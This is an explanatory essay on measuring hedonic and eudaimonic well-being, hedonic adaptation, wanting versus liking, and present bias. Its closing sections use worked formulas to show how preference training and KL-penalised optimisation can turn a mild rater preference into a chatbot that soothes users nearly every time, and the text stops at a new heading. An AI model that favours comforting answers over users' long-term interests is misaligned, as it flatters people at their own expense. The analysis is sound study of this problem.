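Ryff's scales cover six aspects of psychological well-being: self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, purpose in life, personal growth and "environmental mastery", which means shaping one's surroundings to suit one's needs. The original version had 20 questions for each aspect. In *Optimizing Well-Being*, Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff (2002) used three for each in a national survey, chosen to cover the breadth of each idea. As a result, reliability was low, with alphas from .37 for purpose to .59 for self-acceptance.

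Scales of basic psychological needs measure whether people feel free to choose, capable and close to others. Martela and Sheldon (2019) propose using them to assess the eudaimonic side of well-being and to explain how social and economic conditions affect people. Researchers can ask about needs in life generally or during one activity, which makes these scales easier than most to adapt to a conversation. But the needs can be hard to separate. Mekler and Hornbæk discarded their autonomy questions because the answers overlapped too much with those about self-actualisation, or fulfilling one's potential.

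Psychologists also use several broader scales. The Flourishing Scale adds up people's ratings of eight statements about matters such as purpose, supportive relationships, competence and optimism. The PERMA-Profiler covers Seligman's five elements, with three questions on each. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire separately measures whether people feel their lives have meaning and whether they are looking for it.

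The OECD recommends that surveys with room for only one eudaimonic question ask how far people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. It kept this question in 2025 because meaning appears in nearly all the leading theories of eudaimonia and because people's answers about meaning can be distinguished from their answers about life satisfaction. In some languages, however, respondents thought the question was about their achievements. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, by Smith, Frieling and colleagues, reviews a wider concern that the research behind such questions draws too heavily on wealthier countries.

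The table's alphas for the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler come from Goodman and colleagues, those for the PANAS and the needs scales from Mekler and Hornbæk, and those for Ryff's scales from Keyes and colleagues. Researchers usually report alphas above .8 for the WHO-5, the Flourishing Scale and the Meaning in Life Questionnaire.

| Measure | What it asks, in paraphrase | Period | Length | Alpha | Known weaknesses |
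|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | How happy, tense or calm are you? | This moment | One or a few questions, many times | Seldom relevant to single questions | Interrupts people, who may skip signals when busy |
| PANAS | How far does each mood word apply? | From now to "in general" | 20 words | .87 for each list | Favours energetic over calm pleasure |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Is your life close to your ideal? | Life as a whole | 5 statements | .92 | Slow to change; depends on what people compare their lives with |
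| WHO-5 | Have you felt cheerful, calm, active, rested, interested? | Past two weeks | 5 statements | Above .8 | Illness or poor sleep lowers it |
| Ryff's six scales | Do you keep growing, have a purpose, decide for yourself? | Life in general | 18 to 120 statements | .37 to .59 with three per scale | Short versions are unreliable |
| Basic psychological needs scales | Do you feel free, capable, close to others? | Life in general or one activity | 24 statements in a common version | .84 for competence, .89 for relatedness, with two each | Autonomy can blur into other needs |
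| Flourishing Scale | Do you have purpose, support, competence? | Life in general | 8 statements | Above .8 | Every statement is positive, so habitual agreement raises the total |
| PERMA-Profiler | Do you have joy, absorption, love, meaning, achievement? | Life in general | 15 core questions | .58 for engagement to .91 for meaning | Includes pleasant emotion, so it is partly hedonic |
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire | Does your life have a clear purpose? Are you seeking one? | Life at present | 10 statements | Above .8 | Records felt meaning, whatever its basis |

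Relying on self-report is more of a problem for eudaimonic scales than for hedonic ones. A person is the best authority on whether she feels calm, but her partner might disagree with her report that she handles her relationships well. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a conceptual framework that combines self-reports with records of what people do and the conditions they live in. They have not yet tested it in a trial. Jörs (2025), in *Conceptualization and Implementation of Eudaimonic Well-Being in HCI*, developed a questionnaire about users' eudaimonic experience while using a system, and separates that experience from the system's effect on the rest of their lives.

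### One kind of well-being or two

Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King (2008) argued in *Reconsidering happiness* that separating hedonic from eudaimonic happiness had drawbacks for research. They objected that psychologists had no agreed definition or measure of eudaimonia, and that the two kinds of happiness overlap and may work together.

Researchers have mostly used factor analysis to test how far the measures overlap. They assume that people's answers depend on a few hidden quantities, called factors, and estimate how strongly each scale depends on each factor. They also estimate the correlation between the factors, called the latent correlation. It is usually higher than the correlation between raw scores, because random error in the answers lowers the raw correlation.

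Latent correlations between kinds of well-being have often been close to 1. In *Different Types of Well-Being?*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2016) studied 7,617 adults from 109 countries and found correlations above .90 in each of seven world regions. Goodman and colleagues cite a study of 41,461 people by Longo and others that found a correlation of .97 between positive feelings and positive functioning.

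Goodman and colleagues then tested whether Seligman's five elements add anything to the older hedonic measures of satisfaction, happiness and unpleasant mood. They surveyed 517 American adults online and found a latent correlation of .98 between the two sets. Both sets asked about pleasant emotion, which could have inflated the correlation, but removing the overlapping questions lowered it only to .95. The two factors' correlations with 24 character strengths, such as curiosity and self-control, differed by .02 on average. When the researchers grouped participants by their patterns of scores, they found groups that were low, medium or high on everything, but none that felt good and lacked meaning, or had meaning and felt bad.

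The researchers told a general audience in The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?* that the figure of .98 meant "Zero differences". Their paper is more careful and reports an average correlation of .61 between the separate scales. The researchers accept that pleasant emotion and meaning differ and can predict different outcomes, but they reject the idea that such things fall into two separate types.

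Keyes and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using a survey of 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74. They measured life satisfaction, mood over the past 30 days and Ryff's six aspects. A model with two correlated factors fitted clearly better than a model with one, with chi-square, a measure of misfit, falling from 362 to 212. The correlation between the two factors was .84. The fit improved again when they let self-acceptance and environmental mastery depend on both factors, which suggests at least two of Ryff's six scales partly measure how satisfied people are.

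They also looked for people who scored in the top third on one kind of well-being and the bottom third on the other. People high on eudaimonic and low on hedonic well-being tended to be younger, better educated and more open to experience than those with the opposite pattern. Measurement error alone would not explain why the two groups differed in age and education, though any two imperfectly correlated scores will produce some mixed cases. When the researchers used personality and background to tell apart the four extreme groups, nearly 92 per cent of the variation they could explain separated people high on both kinds from people low on both, leaving only a small share for the mixed cases.

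The overlap depends heavily on the method. In this survey, the raw totals correlated at .59, and an exploratory analysis that let every scale depend on both factors gave .45. The figure of .84 came from a confirmatory model in which each scale could depend on only one factor. In such a model, anything that self-acceptance shares with good mood appears as a correlation between the factors, which can make the figure too high. Joshanloo used a more flexible method and found correlations between .36 and .60 among hedonic, eudaimonic and social well-being, and none above .71 in later samples from the Netherlands, New Zealand and Iran.

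Goodman and colleagues tried the flexible method on their own data and still found a correlation of .85 or .86 between the two factors. They object to treating this method as the only proper test and recommend comparing several. One factor grouped good relationships with satisfaction and mood, and the other grouped engagement, meaning and accomplishment. This was not quite the division between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being that either side had in mind.

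Other researchers have looked for a structure compatible with both views. In *The Hierarchical Structure of Well-Being* (2009), Gallagher, Lopez and Preacher tested whether hedonic, eudaimonic and social well-being fit into one hierarchy, with narrower qualities grouped under broader ones. Later researchers have used bifactor models, in which each answer depends on both general well-being and a narrower quality. Goodman and colleagues treat Jovanović's bifactor work as evidence for a single factor with distinct parts.

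The same difficulty arises within hedonic well-being. *A cross-cultural evaluation of Diener's tripartite model of subjective well-being* reports on 8,860 students in 16 countries. A bifactor model fitted their answers well and allowed a general score, but a model that kept satisfaction, pleasant mood and unpleasant mood separate gave a sounder basis for comparing countries. A company that cared only about how good people feel would therefore still lose information by reducing it to one number.

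Defenders of the distinction also say that researchers have been comparing different things under the same names. Veronika Huta and Alan Waterman argued in 2014 that definitions of eudaimonia differ in whether they concern what people seek, what they do, what they experience or how well they function, and that a fair comparison should use only one of these. The choice can make a large difference. When Mekler and Hornbæk asked 266 people to describe one good experience with technology and say what they had been seeking from it, seeking pleasure and seeking growth correlated at only .22. An earlier study of technology use asked people what they experienced, and found a correlation of .82 between enjoyment and a sense of realising one's potential. The correlations may differ because people can seek different things and still enjoy whatever goes well.

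Some researchers have continued their work without taking part in this debate. *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, a chapter reviewing several decades of work on both traditions, does not cover Goodman and colleagues' paper. The omission is reasonable if the aim is to summarise what each tradition found, but it leaves the paper's statistical challenge unanswered.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the questionnaires. In most of these studies, people rated everything about themselves at around the same time, and Goodman and colleagues used the same five answer options for every question. Someone in a good mood, or inclined to agree with positive statements, would score higher on every scale. Reports from friends or family might avoid this problem. Goodman and colleagues know of only one study that used such reports, and it also found no separate types of well-being, though a single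 study is weak evidence.

People who report feeling good usually also report living well, so surveys are unlikely to find large numbers who report only one. But this doesn't show that the two are the same thing. If having close friends and being good at one's work makes people feel good, people who have more of both will score higher on both kinds of scale. Someone who found a way to feel good without friends or work would score high on feeling good but not on living well.

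### Choosing between people and choosing between replies

A company might still conclude that if the two kinds of well-being go together, it can measure the cheaper one. That is sound for some purposes. Let H be a person's hedonic score and E her eudaimonic score, each counted in standard deviations above or below the average. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If the scores correlate at r and the relation between them is a straight line, people with a hedonic score of H have an average eudaimonic score of:

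E = r × H

Suppose the correlation between hedonic and eudaimonic scores is .8, and we pick the person with the highest hedonic score out of 100. If scores are normally distributed, that person will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the hedonic scale, and so about 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 above average on the eudaimonic one. The standard deviation around that prediction is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the person will almost certainly be well above average on both scales. Picking by eudaimonic score instead would give someone about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that scale, which is not much better than 2.0.

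A company's scores contain error, so the relevant correlation is between those observed scores, not the latent one. With the .59 that Keyes and colleagues found for raw totals, the person chosen would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the eudaimonic scale. That would still be good enough for many purposes, such as finding a group of users who are generally doing well.

A conversational system, however, has to select a reply for a particular user. Write H₀ and E₀ for the scores she would have had anyway, and h and e for the changes that a reply makes to them:

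H = H₀ + h

E = E₀ + e

Her starting scores are the same whichever reply she gets, so only h and e affect the comparison. The correlation of .8 describes how starting scores vary across people and doesn't limit how the effects vary across replies. Similarly, taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller.

Suppose the effects of replies on each score have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effects on the two scores correlate at −.5, and users receive replies at random. Pooled across all users, the hedonic and eudaimonic scores would then correlate at (0.80 − 0.005) / 1.01, or about .79. This correlation would barely reveal the conflict between the effects, because people differ from one another far more than one reply changes any of them. But if the system chose the reply out of 100 that most increased the hedonic score, it would raise that score by about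 0.25 and lower the eudaimonic score by about 0.13.

The table gives an invented example with four replies to the woman's question about whether her partner still loves her. Both effects are in points on a scale from 0 to 100 and cover the following two weeks, so the difference between them is not due to the time horizon.

| Reply | Hedonic effect | Eudaimonic effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her he is surely just tired and still loves her | +6 | −3 | +3 |
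| Suggests a film and leaving the question until tomorrow | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Helps her plan what to ask him | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Tells her bluntly that it is over and she should leave | −4 | −1 | −5 |

Across these four replies, the hedonic and eudaimonic effects correlate at about −.5. A system that chose by hedonic effect would reassure her, which would lower her eudaimonic score the most. One that chose by eudaimonic effect would help her plan the conversation, which would make her fortnight slightly worse. Suppose another user starts 30 points higher than her on both scales. That user will still score higher on both, whichever replies the two of them receive. Someone who surveyed them both would therefore see signs that feeling good and living well go together, even though a reply can raise one and lower the other.

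Adding the scores would not help either, because three of the four replies have the same total, even though one comforts her, one distracts her and one prepares her to talk to him. Ruan and colleagues propose limiting how large a loss in any single area can be, so that gains in one area don't hide serious losses in another. In this example, a rule against lowering the eudaimonic score would exclude the reassuring reply and leave a choice between the film and the plan.

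The effects need not conflict. A good explanation of a tax form may leave a user both relieved and more competent, and across different replies to that request the two effects might well be positively correlated. To find out which requests are like the tax form and which are like the woman's question, a company would have to give comparable users different replies at random and measure both kinds of well-being afterwards, because surveys of how happy and fulfilled people are cannot show this. It would need about 1,600 users per reply to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the effects of two replies at the usual significance level.

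## How pleasure and flourishing develop over time in people

An experiment that gave comparable users different replies would also have to specify when to measure their well-being, and which reply was better could depend on the timing. People get used to some pleasures and pains but not to others. They sometimes keep pursuing things that no longer please them, and they often choose relief today that leads to something worse next week. Most of what psychologists and economists know about this comes from studies of marriage, drugs and student life rather than AI.

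### Getting used to good and bad fortune

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a pleasure or displeasure as its cause recurs or persists. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to the way people stop noticing a smell. They proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, so that anyone chasing happiness is on a "hedonic treadmill". The level people return to is sometimes called the set point, and classical theories assumed it was mainly inherited (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*).

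A small model shows how much the strict theory implies. Let x be how good a person's circumstances are and a the level she is used to. What she feels is the difference:

h = x − a

Suppose that each week the level a person is used to (a) moves halfway towards her current level (x). A new comfort worth +5 then feels like +5 in the first week, +2.5 in the second and +1.25 in the third, and the total pleasure never exceeds 10 however long the comfort lasts. If the comfort stops once she is used to it, ordinary life feels like −5, then −2.5, and so on, until she has lost the 10 she gained. On the strict theory, a temporary comfort leaves no one better off overall, and a permanent one brings only a limited gain.

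The hedonic treadmill theory owed much of its appeal to a 1978 study by Brickman and two colleagues. They concluded that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that people with paraplegia were not much less happy than those who could walk. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, re-examined the figures and found that the people with paraplegia were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference.

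Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but revised the theory in five ways. The level people return to is usually positive, since about 80 per cent of respondents in a large international survey said they were very or quite happy. This level differs between people, partly for inborn reasons. Pleasant mood, unpleasant mood and satisfaction each have their own level, and they can move separately. In Australian data, for example, pleasant and unpleasant feelings both declined over the same period of life. A person's level can also change permanently. In a 17-year German survey, 24 per cent of people ended significantly above or below where they had started, and 9 per cent had moved by about two standard deviations or more. Finally, people differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

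How much people adapt depends heavily on what has happened to them. The table shows how life satisfaction changed, on average, in the long-running surveys that Diener and colleagues review.

| Event | What happens to life satisfaction on average |
|---|---|
| Marriage | A short rise, then a fairly quick return to the earlier level |
| Death of a spouse | A deep fall; recovery takes about eight years and is not quite complete |
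| Losing a job | A lasting fall, which seems to persist even after people find new work |
| Divorce | A lasting fall |
| Severe disability | A fall of 1.20 standard deviations among those certified as fully disabled, with very little adaptation over about seven years |

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Some people were still more satisfied many years after marrying than they had been before, while others became less satisfied and stayed so. These changes varied almost as much between people as their initial levels of satisfaction did. Those who had been less satisfied before marrying tended to gain more, perhaps because the happiest people already had plenty of support.

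One explanation for the differences is attention. Some psychologists think that people adapt to a circumstance when they stop noticing it, and that they keep noticing what they cannot explain. If so, a partner's unexplained silence could hurt for longer than a clear answer would, even a bad one. But Diener and colleagues reported that nobody had yet tested the attention theories rigorously, and the results for divorce suggest that a bad answer can also lower a person's well-being for years. The surveys also don't show how quickly the comfort of a reassuring reply wears off, because such a reply is a very different event from a marriage.

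Adaptation creates a conflict between short-term and long-term well-being mainly when people fail to foresee it. Some economists argue that people adapt more fully to income than to health or family life without expecting to, and so spend too much time earning money. Repeated experiences can keep their value, though. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hedonic adaptation*, regular small boosts such as exercise or religious practice may do more lasting good than major events. Adaptation can also affect parts of life that belong to flourishing as well as pleasure, such as marriage, whose average effect on well-being fades.

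### Wanting without liking

People may still care about a pleasure after it fades, contrary to the assumption behind the treadmill. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, distinguish liking, the pleasure taken in a thing, from "wanting", a pull towards it that cues can set off. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because they do not mean a considered wish. Someone can sincerely wish to give up cigarettes and still feel the pull at the sight of a packet.

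The first evidence came from rats, which lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, much as human infants do, so researchers can judge liking from their faces. At the time, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* how researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. The rats no longer ate or drank of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats worked harder for food but didn't seem to like it more.

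In people too, how much someone "wants" a thing can differ from how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

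In an extreme case, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region, in rats whenever they came near a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though nothing suggests that they enjoyed the shocks.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the separation between "wanting" and liking. They argue that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and their cues, sometimes for years, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls. Studies in animals and people now broadly support the separation, though the 2024 review is by the researchers who proposed it. Their claim that it is the main cause of addiction is more disputed.

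The chief rival to Robinson and Berridge's theory is opponent-process theory, according to which each pleasant reaction sets off an unpleasant one that grows with repetition. People then take the drug mostly to escape how they feel without it. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. When a woman seeks reassurance every night because she is frightened, escape from distress looks like a simpler explanation than one based on dopamine.

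Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs and have only recently extended it beyond them. Brain imaging now shows a similar over-reaction to cues in some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters. Uncertainty may strengthen this reaction, since rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that always is. A partner who is warm on some evenings and silent on others might hold someone's attention in the same way, but this extrapolates a long way from experiments with rats and food cues.

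How often someone returns to something is evidence of how strongly she is drawn to it, but researchers have to ask separately whether she still enjoys it, as some have begun to do with chatbot users. Wanting may also be more robust than liking. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's description of the brain systems behind wanting as "large and robust", and of those behind liking as smaller and fragile.

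### Giving the present extra weight

A person can also choose badly between two things she does like and understand. Present bias is the tendency to give whatever happens now more weight than everything that happens later. Economists usually describe it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson brought into wide use in the 1990s. If u₀ is the effect of a choice on well-being now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are its effects in later periods, then its value to the person choosing is:

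U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Both β and δ normally lie between 0 and 1. β shrinks all later effects by the same proportion, while δ shrinks them a little more with each period. Over a few weeks δ is close to 1, so the example below leaves it out.

Suppose reassurance is worth +5 to the woman tonight and −7 next week, when the doubt returns and she has lost a week in which she could have spoken to her partner. The total is −2, so she would be better off without it. But if she weights later effects at β = 0.6, she values it tonight at 5 − 0.6 × 7 = +0.8 and chooses it. Suppose also that an honest talk is worth −6 tonight and +8 next week. The total is +2, but she values it tonight at −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2 and puts it off.

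| Choice | True total | How it looks on the evening | How it looks a week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance (+5, then −7) | −2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| An honest talk (−6, then +8) | +2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

The last column shows how present bias differs from ordinary impatience. A week beforehand, both effects lie in the future and β shrinks them equally, so she judges both choices correctly. She resolves on Sunday to talk to him the following Sunday, but when the evening comes she asks for reassurance instead. A steadily impatient person, who applied the same factor of 0.6 for each week of delay, would value the reassurance at +0.8 on the evening and at 0.6 × 5 − 0.36 × 7 = +0.48 a week before. She would choose it both times, so she would never feel that she had let herself down.

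A present-biased person's wishes conflict over time, so an observer who wants to respect them has to choose which to follow. There is a good case for following the plan she made in advance, since it gives the two weeks equal weight and she would probably endorse it again afterwards. If she knows her own weakness, she may even try to hold herself to the plan, for instance by asking her sister not to discuss the matter with her any more.

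The value 0.6 is only an illustration. She would refuse the reassurance if β were above 5/7, or about 0.71, and many published estimates are closer to 1, particularly those based on choices about money. Reassurance may tempt a frightened person more than money would, but the economists' estimates don't measure how much more.

It also matters whether she knows about the −7. If she thinks the reassurance has no downside, she is mistaken about the facts, and telling her could be enough to change her choice. Present bias is harder to correct with information, because a person can know what next week will be like and still give in tonight.

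### What happens to people who pursue happiness

If people adapt to pleasures and overvalue immediate ones, seeking pleasure might be a poor way to become happy. The best test so far is the ten-day trial in which students added either pleasant or worthwhile activities to their days. Pleasant activities did more for well-being at first, and worthwhile ones did somewhat more after three months. Just after the ten days, the group that added pleasant activities had two clear advantages, in positive mood and freedom from worry. Judging by the test statistics that Huta and Ryan report, these were roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, which are moderate effects for activities that typically took 90 minutes.

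During the trial, students in the eudaimonic group also sought pleasure less than before, and those in the hedonic group sought growth less, although neither group knew the other existed. By three months, both groups had, on average, returned to their old habits. Those who had stayed more eudaimonic than at the start gained more meaning (correlation .59) but were less carefree (−.43). Those who had stayed more hedonic gained more positive mood (.52) and life satisfaction (.40). These correlations come from 33 and 38 people, who chose for themselves whether to carry on, so they are weak evidence that carrying on caused the gains.

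Huta and Ryan found a similar tension when they paged students at intervals and asked what they were doing and why. Students who sought growth more overall also tended to seek pleasure more (a correlation of .46). At any given moment, however, students who were seeking growth more tended to seek pleasure slightly less (−.28). Activities that students did for growth felt meaningful at the time but, on average, no more pleasant than usual.

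Three psychology studies published in 2019 compared the goal of becoming happier with the goal of valuing things such as growth and close relationships more, and things such as money and status less. People who wanted to become happier were less happy at the time, and in the one study that followed them, the goal made no difference to their later happiness. People who wanted to change their values had moved in that direction six and twelve weeks later.

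The comparison is uneven. Unhappy people have more reason to want to be happier, which could account for the first result. Also, deciding to care more about friendship is already a step towards caring more about it, which isn't true of deciding to be happier. The studies show that people can change what they value more readily than how they feel, but not that the new values made anyone's life go better.

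Chen and Zeng (2024), in *Longitudinal well-being through the pursuit of hedonia and eudaimonia*, looked for behaviours that might link the pursuit of pleasure or growth to later well-being. They surveyed 364 Chinese first-year undergraduates at the start of a semester and again about three months later. At the start, students more oriented towards pleasure had lower well-being, while those more oriented towards growth had higher well-being. The more pleasure-oriented students also reported less mastery behaviour (effort to get better at things), which was associated with lower well-being later. The more growth-oriented students reported more mastery behaviour and helping others more, both of which were associated with higher well-being.

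This is a mediation analysis, in which researchers multiply the strength of one link by the strength of the next. To take invented figures, if leaning one standard deviation further towards pleasure goes with 0.2 less mastery, and one standard deviation more mastery goes with 0.3 more well-being, the indirect effect is −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06. The indirect effect can be negative even if pleasure-seekers end the semester no worse off overall, because pleasure may help them in other ways. The students also reported their behaviour in the same final survey as their later well-being, so feeling good at that point may have led them to remember working harder.

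Other studies of Chinese students mostly found the same pattern. *Associations of hedonic and eudaimonic orientations with subjective experience and objective functioning* links seeking pleasure to worse academic performance as well as worse mood, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss as an artifact of self-report. In *Distinct Associations of Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives with Well-Being*, pleasure-seekers were more satisfied with their lives but had more unpleasant feelings and less self-control. *The Associations Between Happiness Motives and Well-Being in China*, which covers two samples of students, found that seeking pleasure was unrelated to better well-being. It attributes the benefits of seeking growth to growth-seekers meeting more of their basic psychological needs. All these students were at an age and in a setting that reward study, and none of the researchers assigned anyone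 to seek pleasure.

The pattern is milder among adults. *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?* followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. People who generally valued happiness more were better off on every measure. But when people came to value it more than they had before, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, and their pleasant and unpleasant feelings both increased. The results were more encouraging in a three-wave study of Filipino adolescents, where those who valued happiness had more positive feelings later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier feelings.

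Part of the disagreement may come from treating seeking enjoyment and avoiding discomfort as one aim. Chen and Zeng separated them in *Happiness motives and mental health mediated by mastery behavior and smartphone addiction*, a study of 623 Chinese undergraduates. Of the two, only avoiding discomfort was associated with harmful patterns of behaviour. The students with the best mental health sought both enjoyment and growth and did little to avoid discomfort. In *The pressure to avoid negative emotions*, Dolan (2021) reports that people who value happiness highly tend to feel they shouldn't have bad feelings, and that this pressure is associated with lower well-being. On this evidence, seeking reassurance every night is a riskier habit than watching a comedy every night, because the whole purpose of reassurance is to make a bad feeling go away.

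### When pleasure helps people flourish

Pleasure can also help people build what they need later. In her broaden-and-build theory, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson argues that fear narrows attention to a threat and a way out, while joy and interest widen the range of things a person thinks of doing. A child who feels safe enough to play learns skills and makes friends, and keeps them after the mood has passed. *When Do Hedonic and Eudaimonic Orientations Lead to Happiness?* uses the theory to explain how seeking pleasure could indirectly improve eudaimonic well-being.

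There is some evidence that feeling good helps people grow. Diener and colleagues cite work by Lyubomirsky, King and Diener showing that good moods make people readier to approach new goals and lead to better outcomes. They suggest that most people's resting mood is above neutral because mild cheerfulness leads people to explore. If they are right, a system or a friend that withheld all comfort for the sake of someone's growth could be removing one of the causes of that growth.

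Pleasure may also be part of living well and not just a means to it. In all four of their studies, Huta and Ryan found that people who sought both pleasure and growth had more vitality and more moments of awe or inspiration than people who sought neither. In two of the studies, those who sought both were also more cheerful and carefree than those who mainly sought growth. These are comparisons between people, so the results may partly reflect that healthy, energetic people do more of everything. But the people who sought both were never significantly worse off than any other group, which is evidence against the idea that enjoying oneself generally interferes with living well.

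The influence can also run from flourishing to pleasure. *Persistent pursuit of need-satisfying goals leads to increased happiness* (Sheldon, Abad et al., 2010) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 181 people from a university community to set goals for six months. Some tried to improve their circumstances, and others tried to feel more autonomous, more competent or closer to other people. Sheldon and colleagues expected only the second kind of goal to produce lasting gains in happiness. The gains came from persistent pursuit, so people may need to keep practising a eudaimonic activity to go on enjoying its results.

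Pleasure and flourishing reinforce each other most reliably when the same activity provides both. Huta and Ryan mention playing an instrument, making art and playing a sport, which people often do both for enjoyment and to improve. Rest can also help if it gives someone the energy for something hard. Pleasure and flourishing work against each other when time spent on one leaves less for the other, as in the students' ten days, or when relief removes the discomfort that would have prompted a person to act.

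A good night's sleep could therefore help the woman with the silent partner in either way. She might wake with enough patience to raise the subject kindly, or feeling that there was no longer anything to discuss. Her mood at breakfast could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require asking what she did next.

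## How training on immediate approval favours comforting answers

The people whose choices train a chatbot never learn what users do after the conversation. Preference training turns these choices into scores, which can turn a mild preference for comforting answers into a strong tendency in the model.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose one reply soothes the woman by telling her that her partner is probably just tired. The other challenges her by asking what has kept her from talking to him. Out of 100 raters, 65 prefer the soothing reply. These figures are invented, but the method is standard. Developers usually assume that each reply has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one reply to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as:

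P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Solving for the gap gives:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

With P = 0.65, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Only the gap matters, since adding 10 to both rewards would leave every probability the same. The reward model, a second model that developers fit to raters' choices, predicts these rewards.

A gap of 0.62 reflects how often raters chose the soothing reply, but not how strongly they preferred it. All 100 raters might lean slightly towards comfort, or 65 might strongly want comfort while 35 want the challenge just as strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers fit one score per reply to people who disagree, with unlimited data the scores rank replies by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda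 count, a voting rule that favours replies few people object to.

Suppose raters also compare three other replies to the woman, which reassure her, suggest watching a film, and help her plan what to ask her partner. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the plan first, the film second and reassurance last. The other 45 rank the film first, reassurance second and the plan last. The film wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons, the plan 55 per cent and reassurance 22.5 per cent. The film scores highest, although most raters prefer the plan. Critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness in this way. A reply that challenges the user seems especially likely to divide raters.

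Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. Doing so here would put the plan first, because it beats each rival by 55 to 45. But it would also discard the 35 dissenters in the comparison between the soothing reply and the challenging one, which would push the gap between those two well above 0.62.

### From a score to a habit

Developers next train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. With nothing to restrain it, the best policy would be to give the top-scoring reply every time, an outcome that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as "preference collapse". Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and training aims to maximise:

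average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones. The penalty weight β sets how much drift costs. If π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y, the best new probability is:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one divides the probability of one reply by that of another:

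π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the original model gave the soothing and the challenging reply equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1. With β = 0.1, the second is exp(6.19), or about 488. The trained model therefore gives the soothing reply about 488 times for each challenging one, or about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The result is so lopsided because dividing the gap by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Their odds were 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1, and 1.86 to the tenth power is close to 500. The penalty does little to stop this, because moving from 50 to 99.8 per cent soothing replies raises the average reward by 0.31 and the penalty by only 0.07. The table shows how often the trained model would give the soothing reply under other assumptions.

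| Raters who prefer the soothing reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 96% | 99.8% |

(Some papers, including the one by Halpern and colleagues, use β for the inverse of this weight, so that a larger β means more drift.)

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split if it started at half and half. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the original model's tendencies can also outweigh the raters' preferences, since this training cannot produce a reply that the original model never gives, however strongly raters prefer it. If the original model had soothed the woman only once in a thousand replies, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 33 per cent.

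Rafailov and colleagues devised a popular method that trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Its optimum is the same as that of training with a reward model, so it favours comforting answers just as strongly.

### Why real training is less extreme

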